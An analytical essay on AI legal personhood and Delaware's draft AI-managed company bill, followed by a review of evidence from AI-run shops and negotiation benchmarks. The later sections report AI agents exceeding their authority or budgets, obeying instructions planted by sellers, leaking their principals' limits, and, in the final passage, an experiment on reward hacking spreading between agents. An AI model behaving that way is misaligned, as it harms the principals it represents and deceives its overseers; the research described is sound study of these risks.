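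Personhood would not have to replace human responsibility. A statute could make the AI system liable and keep its operator fully liable too, much as an employee and her employer can both be liable for the same accident. This only partly answers the Pope's concern, because people may stop looking for a human culprit once they have an artificial one. When a bank blames "the system" for a lost payment, customers already struggle to find out who made the mistake. The bank's excuse would sound better if the law recognised the system as a wrongdoer. Blaming the developer isn't always right either, since the company that gave a purchasing agent a login with no spending limit may deserve more of the blame.

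### Idols and rivers

The economist Shruti Rajagopalan objects on historical grounds. In the abstract of her paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. Law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, from the Roman *universitas* (a body such as a town or guild) to the company, the Hindu idol, the *waqf* (an Islamic endowment) and the river. These nonhuman persons have acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents, by contrast, act in the world without legal status, and sometimes nobody can identify a human responsible for them.

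Two examples show how the older arrangement works. In 1925 a Calcutta family was fighting over where to keep its idol, which Indian law treated as a person. The Privy Council, then the highest court for British India, held that the idol needed a representative of its own with no stake in the dispute. A 2017 New Zealand statute made the Whanganui River a legal person and gave it two human guardians, one nominated by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river.

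Rajagopalan warns against "bare personhood", which would let an AI agent be named in a lawsuit but provide no representative, no assets and no way to make it stop. The history she recounts is strong evidence against bare personhood, but not against every form of AI personhood, since a legislature could require each AI person to have a human guardian, a fund and an off switch.

A river does not sign contracts, so its guardians make its legal decisions and answer for them, but an AI agent's guardian would answer for decisions the agent made itself. Officials in the Indian state of Uttarakhand faced the prospect of similar liability in 2017, when a court declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons and named officials as their guardians. The state asked India's Supreme Court to intervene, partly because it was unclear whether flood victims could now sue those officials. The Supreme Court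 suspended the ruling.

A sensible guardian would therefore want to approve the AI agent's large contracts in advance. But the more she controlled, the more she, rather than the AI agent, would be exercising the powers of a party. If she approved nothing, she would be much like an official who signs files without reading them.

Technology could do some of an officeholder's work. A public register could help a court find an AI agent, and replacing an agent is easier than replacing a company director. Questioning it is harder, because its account of why it did something may be wrong. Prosecution would achieve little beyond taking its money and shutting it down. Rajagopalan's alternative, which includes registration and proof of ability to pay, doesn't require personhood for the AI agent and makes a human ultimately answerable again.

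### Europe's "electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually creating a special legal status for robots. The most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Parliament suggested the status might also apply where robots made autonomous decisions or dealt independently with third parties, which would have covered contracts. The resolution could not create the status, because normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation.

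The Commission never proposed such a status. In 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against it. In 2019 an expert group the Commission had appointed concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes, because existing persons could be made liable for the harm the systems caused. Parliament itself took the same view in an October 2020 resolution on liability for AI. The 2017 proposal was mainly meant to secure compensation, and lawmakers decided they could do this without creating a new kind of person.

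### American bans

Some American states have gone further and ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, after the bill's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights and brothels staffed by robots. In 2024, Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for entities including AI, animals and parts of nature.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts North Dakota among the states with such a law. Liebman explains that its legislature removed the prohibition from the bill, which would also have covered companies, and passed only a general definition of "person". Tennessee also chose a definition, and according to FastDemocracy, its April 2026 act excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the word "person" in the state's code. When announcing the bill, Tennessee House Republicans cited companies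 that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who had tried to run AI systems for public office.

Ohio's bill is the most detailed. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), it would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, holding leadership positions in a business or bearing liability. The sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told News From The States that he wanted courts to make clear that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". The Ohio Legislature's record lists the bill as still in a House committee. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after April.

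Claggett's aim is close to that of Bryson and colleagues, and a ban is a simple way to achieve it. A ban doesn't require a legislature to declare what AI systems feel, which is a scientific and philosophical question. The Regulatory Review complains that these laws close the question permanently and proposes that they expire unless legislators renew them. A legislature can repeal its own statute, so the question isn't closed permanently, but repeal takes effort and an expiry date would force a debate. Utah's law may also not survive in its present form. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged it, arguing that it interferes with the separation of powers.

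The bans would make no difference to the $80,000 order, which the law already treats as the manufacturer's. They matter more to whether a future AI system could own property, but there may be a way around them even then. Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of companies that operate through AI.

### A company with nobody in it

The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that software could already get most of the benefits of personhood by controlling a company. He relied on the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members. An LLC's operating agreement is a contract that can set almost any rules for running it. His method works like this:

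1. A woman forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She gives the program access to the company's bank account and withdraws as a member.
4. The company continues without members, under the agreement she left behind.

Only the company is a legal person. But the program decides what the company buys, sells and signs, so the difference might hardly matter to a supplier. A law like Idaho's might not prevent this arrangement, because the state would have granted personhood to a company and not to an AI system.

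The argument depends on the fourth step. Many statutes dissolve an LLC after a set period without members, which is 90 days in one influential model. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override such a rule, or that two of these companies could own each other, so that each had a member. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on the legal status of AI, rejects this reading of the statutes. Legislators gave owners freedom to organise their businesses, and a judge may well doubt that they also meant to allow businesses with no owners. A Delaware bill would instead provide explicitly for AI-managed companies.

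Rhee makes a broader objection in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*. He argues that nobody should run a firm without being subject to duties and accountability, and that no autonomous thing should run one if the law cannot apply these to it. The program in Bayern's company fails this test unless somebody designs a way to hold it to account, and Rhee considers contracts as one possible method. But a contract needs somebody willing to enforce it, and Bayern's company has no members left to notice if its money is wasted and sue, as the members of an ordinary LLC can sue a wasteful manager.

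An LLC must normally have a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers on its behalf. A supplier with an unpaid invoice could therefore sue Bayern's company and collect from whatever was in its account. The registered agent would have no power to change the program's instructions and might not know what the company did.

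## How would Delaware's AI-managed company work?

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with an AI agent as its manager. Unlike in Bayern's scheme, the owner could not withdraw and leave the company running, because each AIC must have exactly one member and must close if it loses that member. An AIC also cannot be the member of another AIC, so two AICs could not stay open by serving as each other's member.

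*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that the bill was still a draft and had not been introduced in the state legislature. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, because it imposes a tax and fees.

### Where the draft came from

John Nay, who founded the AI company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science*, "Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law". *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) reports that the essay found no clear legal bar, in several states, to a company run entirely by an AI agent. Bayern's claim is similar and has the same weakness, because a judge might reject such a company even if no law clearly prohibits it.

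In 2025 Delaware's legislature passed a joint resolution in favour of a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials relax some rules for a limited time. Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) noted that the sandbox would still need legislation. Government Technology reported that the state's AI commission wanted to begin with corporate governance because so many companies are incorporated in Delaware. The commission formed a subcommittee to draft the rules, and the secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, set up a separate group to work out a structure, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025).

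Some of the proposal's main supporters would gain from it. Norm Ai leads the state-industry partnership developing the framework. Delaware already collects more than $2 billion a year in company taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state's revenues. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax, so the state would earn money from the companies it regulates. These interests don't make the proposal a bad one.

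### Getting into the sandbox

Only an organisation formed under Delaware law may apply. The chapter on AICs would let a human be the member, but the sandbox rules take priority and exclude individuals. Still, almost anyone can form a Delaware LLC and apply through it.

The applicant describes what it wants to test, the risks to its trading partners and the public, and how it would wind the test down. It lists the state laws it wants to be exempt from and proves that it has enough capital and that the AIC will too. It must also swear that it can shut the AI agent down.

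A committee decides on each application. Its ten voting members are the secretary of state, who chairs it, the attorney general, the chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, the chair of the AI commission, two lawyers, two people with experience of AI, and two others chosen by the secretary of state. The secretary of state or her nominee, acting as administrator, has ten business days to review the application. The committee can take longer, but it normally has 30 days from the filing date to decide, which is not much time to find out how an unfamiliar AI system behaves.

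The committee can exempt a participant from a state law only if the agency in charge of that law agrees. It cannot exempt anyone from criminal or consumer protection law, and participants can still be sued for damages.

A rejected applicant has no appeal. The draft also rules out review of the committee's rules and decisions under the state's Administrative Procedures Act. The chief justice, as a member of the committee, would therefore be one of the few judges with any say over admissions. His court hears appeals from the Court of Chancery, which would decide disputes about AICs' transactions. He could send a deputy to the committee or stay out of those appeals, but leaving him off the committee would be simpler.

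### Which powers would the AI agent hold?

The AI agent manages the AIC's affairs and conducts its business. The draft adds, "The manager is an agent of the AIC." This departs from the Restatement of Agency, under which computer programs cannot be agents because they are not persons. The draft therefore defines "person" to mean an AI agent when the word refers to the manager. It does not give the AI agent any right to own property or go to court for itself.

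If the AI agent orders valves, the AIC is the buyer, so it owns the valves and owes the price. The AI agent has the role of delegate. It is also nearly a signatory, since it must document each of its actions in a signed record. In Hohfeld's terms, the AI agent would hold a power to change the AIC's legal position, and when it used that power, it would be exercising the AIC's own power to contract.

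| Power | Who holds it | Who decides when to use it |
|---|---|---|
| To be a party to contracts and own property | The AIC | Normally the AI agent |
| To bind the AIC by acting for it | The AI agent | The AI agent |
| To sue to enforce the AIC's rights | The AIC | The member |
| To pay profits to the member | The AIC | The AI agent or the member |
| To choose the AI agent and change its training | The member | The member |
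| To change the AIC's stated purpose | The member | The member |
| To close the AIC voluntarily | The member | The member |

Under the draft, only the member may start and pursue a case in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. The AI agent might prepare the papers, or run the defence when somebody else sues. That is less control over lawsuits than the draft's supporters suggest. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who led the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue at its agent's direction.

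On paper, the AI agent would also have a duty to follow the operating agreement, the AIC's internal rulebook. The AIC and the member may enforce that agreement, but the AI agent has no money for them to recover, so in practice they would have to retrain or replace it. The draft does not list the AI agent among those who can enforce the agreement. If the agreement promised it a certain amount of computing power and the member cut the supply, the AI agent could not enforce that promise.

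Under the draft, the member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. The draft does not explicitly impose these duties on the AI agent, although a court might infer a duty of loyalty from its status as an agent. This is close to the arrangement in which an institution gives an AI agent powers and leaves the duties that matter with somebody else.

### What the AI agent knows and intends

Delaware's draft relies on presumptions to establish knowledge, whereas the majority in *Quoine* looked at what the programmer knew. The draft presumes that the AI agent and the AIC both know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent human being could reasonably have foreseen.

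These rules would make it easier to handle a case where an AI agent buys $800 valves mistakenly listed at $8. A capable AI agent can work out that $8 is an error, so the AIC would be presumed to know this unless it could show otherwise. The seller would not have to find evidence in a log that the agent knew.

But the presumption about knowledge may go too far. It is wider than the rule of imputed knowledge that worried DeMott, because it covers facts that the AI agent could have worked out but didn't, whether or not they matter to the deal. Proving that a model could not have worked out a fact would be hard. A narrower rule might cover facts that the AI agent had in front of it, or that a competent human in the same trade would have worked out.

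### When does the member have to pay?

The member must put in enough cash, or securities that are easy to turn into cash, to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". For that, an AIC must meet all of these conditions:

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has sufficient capital for its kind of business.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its total assets exceed its total liabilities, including possible future ones, plus a minimum capital amount.
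- Its cash and similar assets at least equal that minimum.

The secretary of state would set the minimum capital, and the draft gives no figure. The member must keep adding capital as needed to maintain that minimum, and the AIC may not pay out profits before it closes if doing so would take its capital below the minimum.

In return, the AIC's debts are its own. If the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the disputed act, a creditor cannot make the member pay merely by arguing that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent. This protection is the AIC's main advantage over an ordinary LLC, whose creditors can sometimes use such arguments to make the owner pay.

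The protection does not cover a member that used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. The draft defines "willful" to include violations by someone who should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. A member is also liable if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

These exceptions depend on what the *member* did or knew. If the AI agent decides by itself to sell valves with invented test certificates, the AIC is liable, and the draft presumes that the AI agent intended the deception. But if the member knew nothing about the certificates, it has not used the AIC for fraud. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that critics question whether the exceptions are enough when software makes the decisions and humans collect the profits. The draft lets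 the member see all of the AIC's records, but would be better if it also required the member to check them.

### A late delivery

Suppose a valve maker forms an AIC to sell its valves and gives it $200,000 in cash. The minimum capital amount is $100,000, and the AIC has no debts. Its AI agent promises to deliver valves to a factory by 1 March. The valves arrive two months late, the factory has to stop production, and a court orders the AIC to pay $900,000 in damages.

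The AIC has $200,000, which leaves the factory $700,000 short. The valve maker may have to cover the difference, depending on how two parts of the draft interact.

The AIC appears to have been adequately capitalized when it made and broke the promise, because its $200,000 exceeded its liabilities plus the minimum. The factory might argue that $200,000 was never sufficient for a business that took on contracts of this size. If that argument succeeded, the factory would still have to prove that the AIC was merely the valve maker's instrument.

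The duty to add capital gives the factory a better argument. Once the AIC owes $900,000, it needs assets of more than $1,000,000 to be adequately capitalized again, so the valve maker has to add slightly more than $800,000. The draft lets a creditor enforce this duty on the AIC's behalf. The AIC could then pay the factory in full, and the valve maker would get back roughly $100,000 when the AIC closed. Its total loss would be $900,000, the same as it would have lost without limited liability.

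The valve maker would reply that the draft protects members from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". It would argue that the duty to add capital covers ordinary shortfalls and was not meant to make the member pay a judgment. The possible results are roughly these:

| Situation | The factory receives | The valve maker loses |
|---|---|---|
| The duty covers the judgment, and the valve maker can pay | $900,000 | $900,000 |
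| The duty does not cover the judgment | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| The duty covers the judgment, but the valve maker formed the AIC through an LLC with no other assets | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The factory's reading fits the text better. The capital test counts *all* liabilities, and a creditor's right to enforce the duty would be of little use if the duty stopped applying when the AIC couldn't pay. But that reading defeats the purpose Zeberkiewicz described for the form, which was to keep owners from being automatically liable for the company's debts. Legislators should decide which result they want and write it into the bill. They should also fix the rule on indemnities, which, read literally, might let the valve maker pay in the $800,000 and then ask the AIC to return it.

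Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that Ann Lipton, a professor of business law, questioned whether the AIC would provide the intended protection. The duty to add capital is a good reason to share her doubt. According to TechSpot, Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the protection seemed too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough. Lipton's doubt fits the first row of the table, and Baker's criticism fits the second and third.

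The third row is the most worrying. An applicant must prove at the start that it has enough capital, but the continuing duty concerns the AIC's capital, not the member's. The committee may attach conditions to its approval, so it could require a guarantee or insurance.

### What the other side must be told

During a test, an AIC may deal only with organisations. A shop such as Andon Market, a San Francisco store that an AI agent manages, could not use the sandbox to sell to ordinary customers. Before dealing with an organisation, the AIC must disclose:

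- the member's name, contact details and registration number;
- that the test is authorized and that the member has limited liability;
- that Delaware does not endorse what the AIC is testing;
- when the test will end, and that it may end early;
- where to complain;
- that any dispute over the transaction must go to Delaware's Court of Chancery.

The Court of Chancery decides company cases without a jury. Its judges have a lot of experience with disputes over who may bind a company, but a small supplier in Texas might dislike having to sue in Delaware over a $5,000 invoice.

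The list does not include how much money the AIC has. The factory in the example would have learned that the valve maker had limited liability, but not that the AIC held only $200,000. The committee can require further disclosures, and it should require AICs to disclose their funds.

Anyone who deals with an AIC also has to read its documents. The draft treats outsiders as knowing everything in the AIC's public filings, and everything in the operating agreement if they have received a copy. If a manufacturer bought its parts through an AIC, it could write a $50,000 limit on orders into the operating agreement and send its suppliers a copy. A supplier that then accepted an $80,000 order would find it hard to argue that the AI agent had apparent authority.

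The rule could also hurt a supplier that acted reasonably. An AIC has power to act only within the purpose stated in its public filing. If an AIC that exists to trade valves orders a truck, it might later argue that it had no power to buy one. Delaware's ordinary corporation law generally prevents companies from escaping contracts in this way, but the draft has no similar rule.

### Stopping a test

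A participant must complete its test within 24 months of receiving its registration number, but it can stop earlier. The programme lasts 30 months from when the Act takes effect. The Act expires 36 months after its enactment unless the legislature extends it.

The administrator can suspend a test immediately and order the AIC to close if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the participant has broken the law, gone beyond the approved test or harmed the state's residents, or is about to. The participant can appeal to the committee but not to a court. The secretary of state chairs the committee and may also be the administrator, so the person who suspended the test could lead the committee that hears the appeal. Quick suspension makes sense for software that can place thousands of orders in an hour, but the law could still let a court review the decision afterwards.

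A creditor, the secretary of state or the attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery to close an AIC that has too little capital, acts unlawfully or outside its purpose, or has had no AI agent for 30 days. If the AI agent stops working, the member has to run the business until it appoints another agent.

When an AIC closes, some creditors have three years to sue from the date it publishes a notice. If it closes near the end of the programme, that period would run well past the Act's expiry. Other Delaware law may preserve these claims, but the bill itself should do so.

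### Supporters, critics and Congress

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business regardless of what legislators do, and that a ban would fail. If the United States offers AI-run businesses no legal form that holds them accountable, they expect these businesses to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. A recognised legal form would make an AI agent's conduct traceable and give injured parties a defined entity to claim against. They also point out that the modern corporation was controversial before it became widespread. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, told its June meeting that AI agents were already making transactions and that no one was clearly accountable when things went wrong.

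Existing law identifies a responsible party more often than Callahan suggests, because courts and statutes normally treat a machine's order as the act of the company using it. A business that registers with Delaware, names its member and submits to audits would have been easy to find anyway, and businesses that want to hide will not apply. The offshore argument is therefore a weak reason to give limited liability to businesses that register.

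The capital rules are a better argument for the proposal. Delaware sets no minimum capital for an ordinary LLC, so the factory could be safer dealing with an AIC than with an LLC that used the same AI agent. Officials would also see records of how AI agents behave in real trade before legislators decide on permanent rules. But stricter capital rules would give a business less reason to choose an AIC over an LLC, unless it wants one of the exemptions.

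The public would see very little of those records. Quinn raises concerns about transparency because, under the draft, Delaware's Freedom of Information Act would not apply to records that participants submit to the regulators. The exemption covers proof of capital and periodic reports, as well as trade secrets, which the Act already protects. Other government agencies, auditors and grand juries could still receive the records, and the committee must publish a final report. But the four legislators who would be nonvoting members of the committee would have to keep its records confidential, so they might learn of a serious failure and be unable to tell their colleagues before a legislative vote. The state could protect trade secrets and still publish each AIC's capital and a summary of every serious incident.

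Jenkins, who writes about company law, objects to the idea. He asks why anyone would want a legal entity that protects the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, from liability. The comparison is unfair for an ordinary business, such as one that sells valves, but the draft allows an AIC to pursue any lawful purpose except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he conceded that it could but said he didn't believe a company would do that in the real world. The committee could refuse such an application, but a list of excluded activities would rule it out with certainty.

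On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about the proposal. According to TechSpot, Comer wanted details of safety assessments and industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. His press release announced an investigation into the potential for harm and the lack of transparency (Targeted News Service). Meyer's office told reporters only that it was reviewing the letter. Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), so Comer will probably lose the chair before Delaware's legislators vote on the bill.

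## How well do AI agents use the authority they are given?

Delaware's test would give officials records of how AI agents run a business, but some evidence already exists. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems on real jobs, has let AI agents run small shops since 2025. The shops involve real money and difficult customers, but nobody has run an identical shop under a human manager, so most comparisons with people rest on someone's judgement. Researchers have also had AI agents bargain in simulated markets, where the same negotiation can be repeated hundreds of times.

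### An office shop

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with the customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic staff. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler, and its employees filled the shelves.

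The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said it would keep the request in mind. Another customer questioned the 25% staff discount, since nearly all the customers were staff. The agent announced a plan to abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days. Anthropic judged that the agent had done worse than a human manager would be expected to do.

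Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent did much better. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, could always see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It had no means of payment, so it had to check with a human before buying anything. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the better model. The company counts the required research among the changes that helped most.

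Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80%. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots. Similarly, a second signature on a contract gives less protection if the second signatory is likely to make the same mistakes as the first.

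People who set out to trick the agent could still do so. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 federal law bans such contracts. Few human shopkeepers would have known about that law, but other mistakes were more basic. When someone reported shoplifting, the agent tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to employ anyone and the pay was well below California's minimum wage. It also mistook a vote on the chief executive's name for an election and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job.

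Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the model to be helpful, which made it act more like the customers' friend than a shopkeeper. When the business's interests conflicted with those of the person in the chat, the agent tended to favour the person.

Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* exploited this when they tried the system in their newsroom. The agent gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, and the trial ended more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better at the vending business. He has an interest in saying so, but a human shopkeeper might also struggle with customers like these.

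### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The company gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and access to the bank account, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock of books, candles, prints and games, set the prices and opening hours, and picked the staff.

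Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop had taken in roughly $25,000 from 800 sales after about four months. The agent's computing alone cost about $26,000, more than the shop's total sales. Just under $62,000 of the original budget remained. Many new shops lose money at first, and a stronger or cheaper model might do better, so one shop's accounts are weak evidence about AI managers in general.

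Some of the agent's decisions were plainly odd, however. It priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48 when the label underneath gave the regular price as $25. It also wanted no price tags, so that customers would have to ask it for each price over a telephone in the shop. The staff labelled the goods anyway, though the agent still decided the prices. The agent had also failed to get permits for the awning and the shop sign, which one employee thought a human manager would have obtained long before.

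The agent could also be too slow to use its authority. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna gave the employee warnings and extra training but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. It then recommended dismissal, which humans at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner.

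Luna never had the power to dismiss anyone, because Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone at the shop. This protected the employee from a hasty decision by software, but it did less to help the colleagues who had turned up on time for months.

Andon Labs also has an AI-run café in Stockholm, whose agent ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. To avoid fresh tomatoes spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the fresh sandwiches. These purchases broke no limit. A spending cap protects a company against large mistakes but doesn't prevent frequent small ones like these.

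### Bargaining for someone else

A buyer can stay within budget and still get a poor price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a December 2025 test of how well AI agents bargain for individual people. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an AI agent with a $100 budget. For a week, the agents advertised and haggled over the goods in the office chat, and they closed deals without consulting the employees first.

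In the version of the market whose trades counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic secretly ran three other versions at the same time, and in two of them each employee had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

The stronger model, Opus, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, it earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku selling. Yet the employees hardly noticed. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who were represented by each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred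 what Haiku got them.

An agent that bargains on someone's behalf is hard to supervise, because the principal sees only the deal it made and not the one a better agent would have made. Telling the agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave those instructions. But the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and few had any reason to cheat, while a supplier with a sales target might be less friendly.

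A stronger model does not always get more for its principal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated a supply chain in which either GPT-5.2 or the much weaker GPT-4o-mini acted as the buyer. When the deals were worth more, GPT-5.2 left the supplier $2,823 of the gains, while GPT-4o-mini left only $1,699. GPT-4o-mini was a less reliable negotiator, but it kept more for the buyer when it succeeded.

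A manufacturer might welcome the more even split, because a supplier that makes a decent profit is more likely to deliver on time. But the manufacturer should make that decision. An agent that gives away its principal's money because it was trained to prefer fairness is a poor buyer, even though it takes no bribe and breaks no instruction.

AI agents also seem reluctant to walk away from negotiations. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated business for a year, and only 73 of the 12,060 negotiations they completed with honest suppliers ended without a deal. The models differed more in the prices they got. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the range over which it could bargain, and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. If a supplier asked $100 but would have accepted $80, Claude would have paid roughly $84 and Kimi roughly $88. The models also left 10.9% of the negotiations they opened unfinished,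 much as Luna lost track of its attendance policy.

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller agent bargained with several buyers at once. General-purpose models that closed more deals usually accepted lower prices. DeepSeek-V3.1 got the best prices of these models but made a sale in only 53.9% of the tests. A much smaller model that the researchers trained specifically for bargaining got better prices and closed more deals. But it practised against the same fixed buyer model it faced in the test, so it might do less well against human buyers.

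Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) tested a larger market, in which AI agents shopped for simulated customers and other AI agents represented businesses. The customers' agents strongly tended to take the first acceptable offer, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from making a better offer. Human buyers in a hurry do this too, but a company that uses an AI agent expects it to compare 50 suppliers, since that is one of the few things it can obviously do better than a person.

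### Staying within the limit

The manufacturer complains that the agent ignored its $50,000 limit when it placed the $80,000 order. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured how often agents exceed their budgets when a seller begs for more money. An open-weight model with 30 billion parameters agreed to a price above its budget in 7.81% of negotiations. After the researchers trained it by rewarding good deals, the rate fell to 0.20%. The trained model also scored 0.70 on the paper's measure of bargaining, compared with 0.38 for gpt-5.4.

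For a company that placed 500 orders a year with sellers like this, the change would reduce overspending from about 39 orders to one. The improvement came from training on this task, not from a bigger model. But even one such order can be expensive if nothing limits its size, and a payment card with a fixed cap would stop all 39.

A seller can also attack the agent directly by including instructions to it in an ordinary message. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested this with 17 models, each bargaining for a user in 1,435 scenarios involving matters such as privacy and consent. Depending on the model, agents followed the planted instructions in 5% to 57% of the cases where they received them. When the other side used a pretext to ask for a private fact or the user's limit, agents revealed it in 2% to 56% of cases. A supplier that learns the manufacturer would pay up to $50,000 has little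 reason to accept $40,000.

Overall, the models represented their users faithfully in 6% to 75% of scenarios. A simple program that followed fixed, cautious rules did so in 92%. The test's limited set of situations favored the program, which probably couldn't have handled an open-ended negotiation such as selling a broken bike to a stranger in an office chat. Still, its score suggests that companies should leave the strict parts of a delegate's job, such as keeping the limit secret, to ordinary software where they can.

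Some models resist crude tricks much better than others. In the Magentic Marketplace, businesses that planted instructions in their messages got GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to send them all the payments, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. Newer models still have trouble with the subtler task of recognising who is entitled to give an instruction. In Wei and colleagues' office experiment, gpt-6.1-sol usually dropped a promise when a colleague with no authority over it told it to. AI agents can also misjudge how much their own principal has allowed. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as giving wider permission than was meant.

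Human employees fall for impostors as well. Criminals often pose as a chief executive or a supplier by email and persuade someone in the accounts department to make a payment. The FBI recorded about $2.9 billion in losses from this kind of fraud in 2023. Nobody knows how many such emails employees ignored, so this figure can't be compared with the 5% to 57% for AI agents. AI agents do have a weakness that accounts departments lack, because an attacker who finds a message that works on one copy of a model can send it to every company that uses the same model.

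None of these tests covered the conflict that Riedl and Desai worry about, in which the company that runs the agent has a deal with one of the sellers. The agent in Anthropic's office shop favoured its customers over the business because they were persuasive, though nobody had designed it to. A hidden preference for certain sellers would be harder to find. Project Deal's results suggest that users would not notice it from the prices they paid.

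### Copying a colleague's cheating

A company that uses one purchasing agent may soon use twenty that share records of their orders, and experiments on single agents may then be misleading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them not to rig a program to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. Some agents could also read a file showing their teammates' earlier work and whether the system had accepted it.

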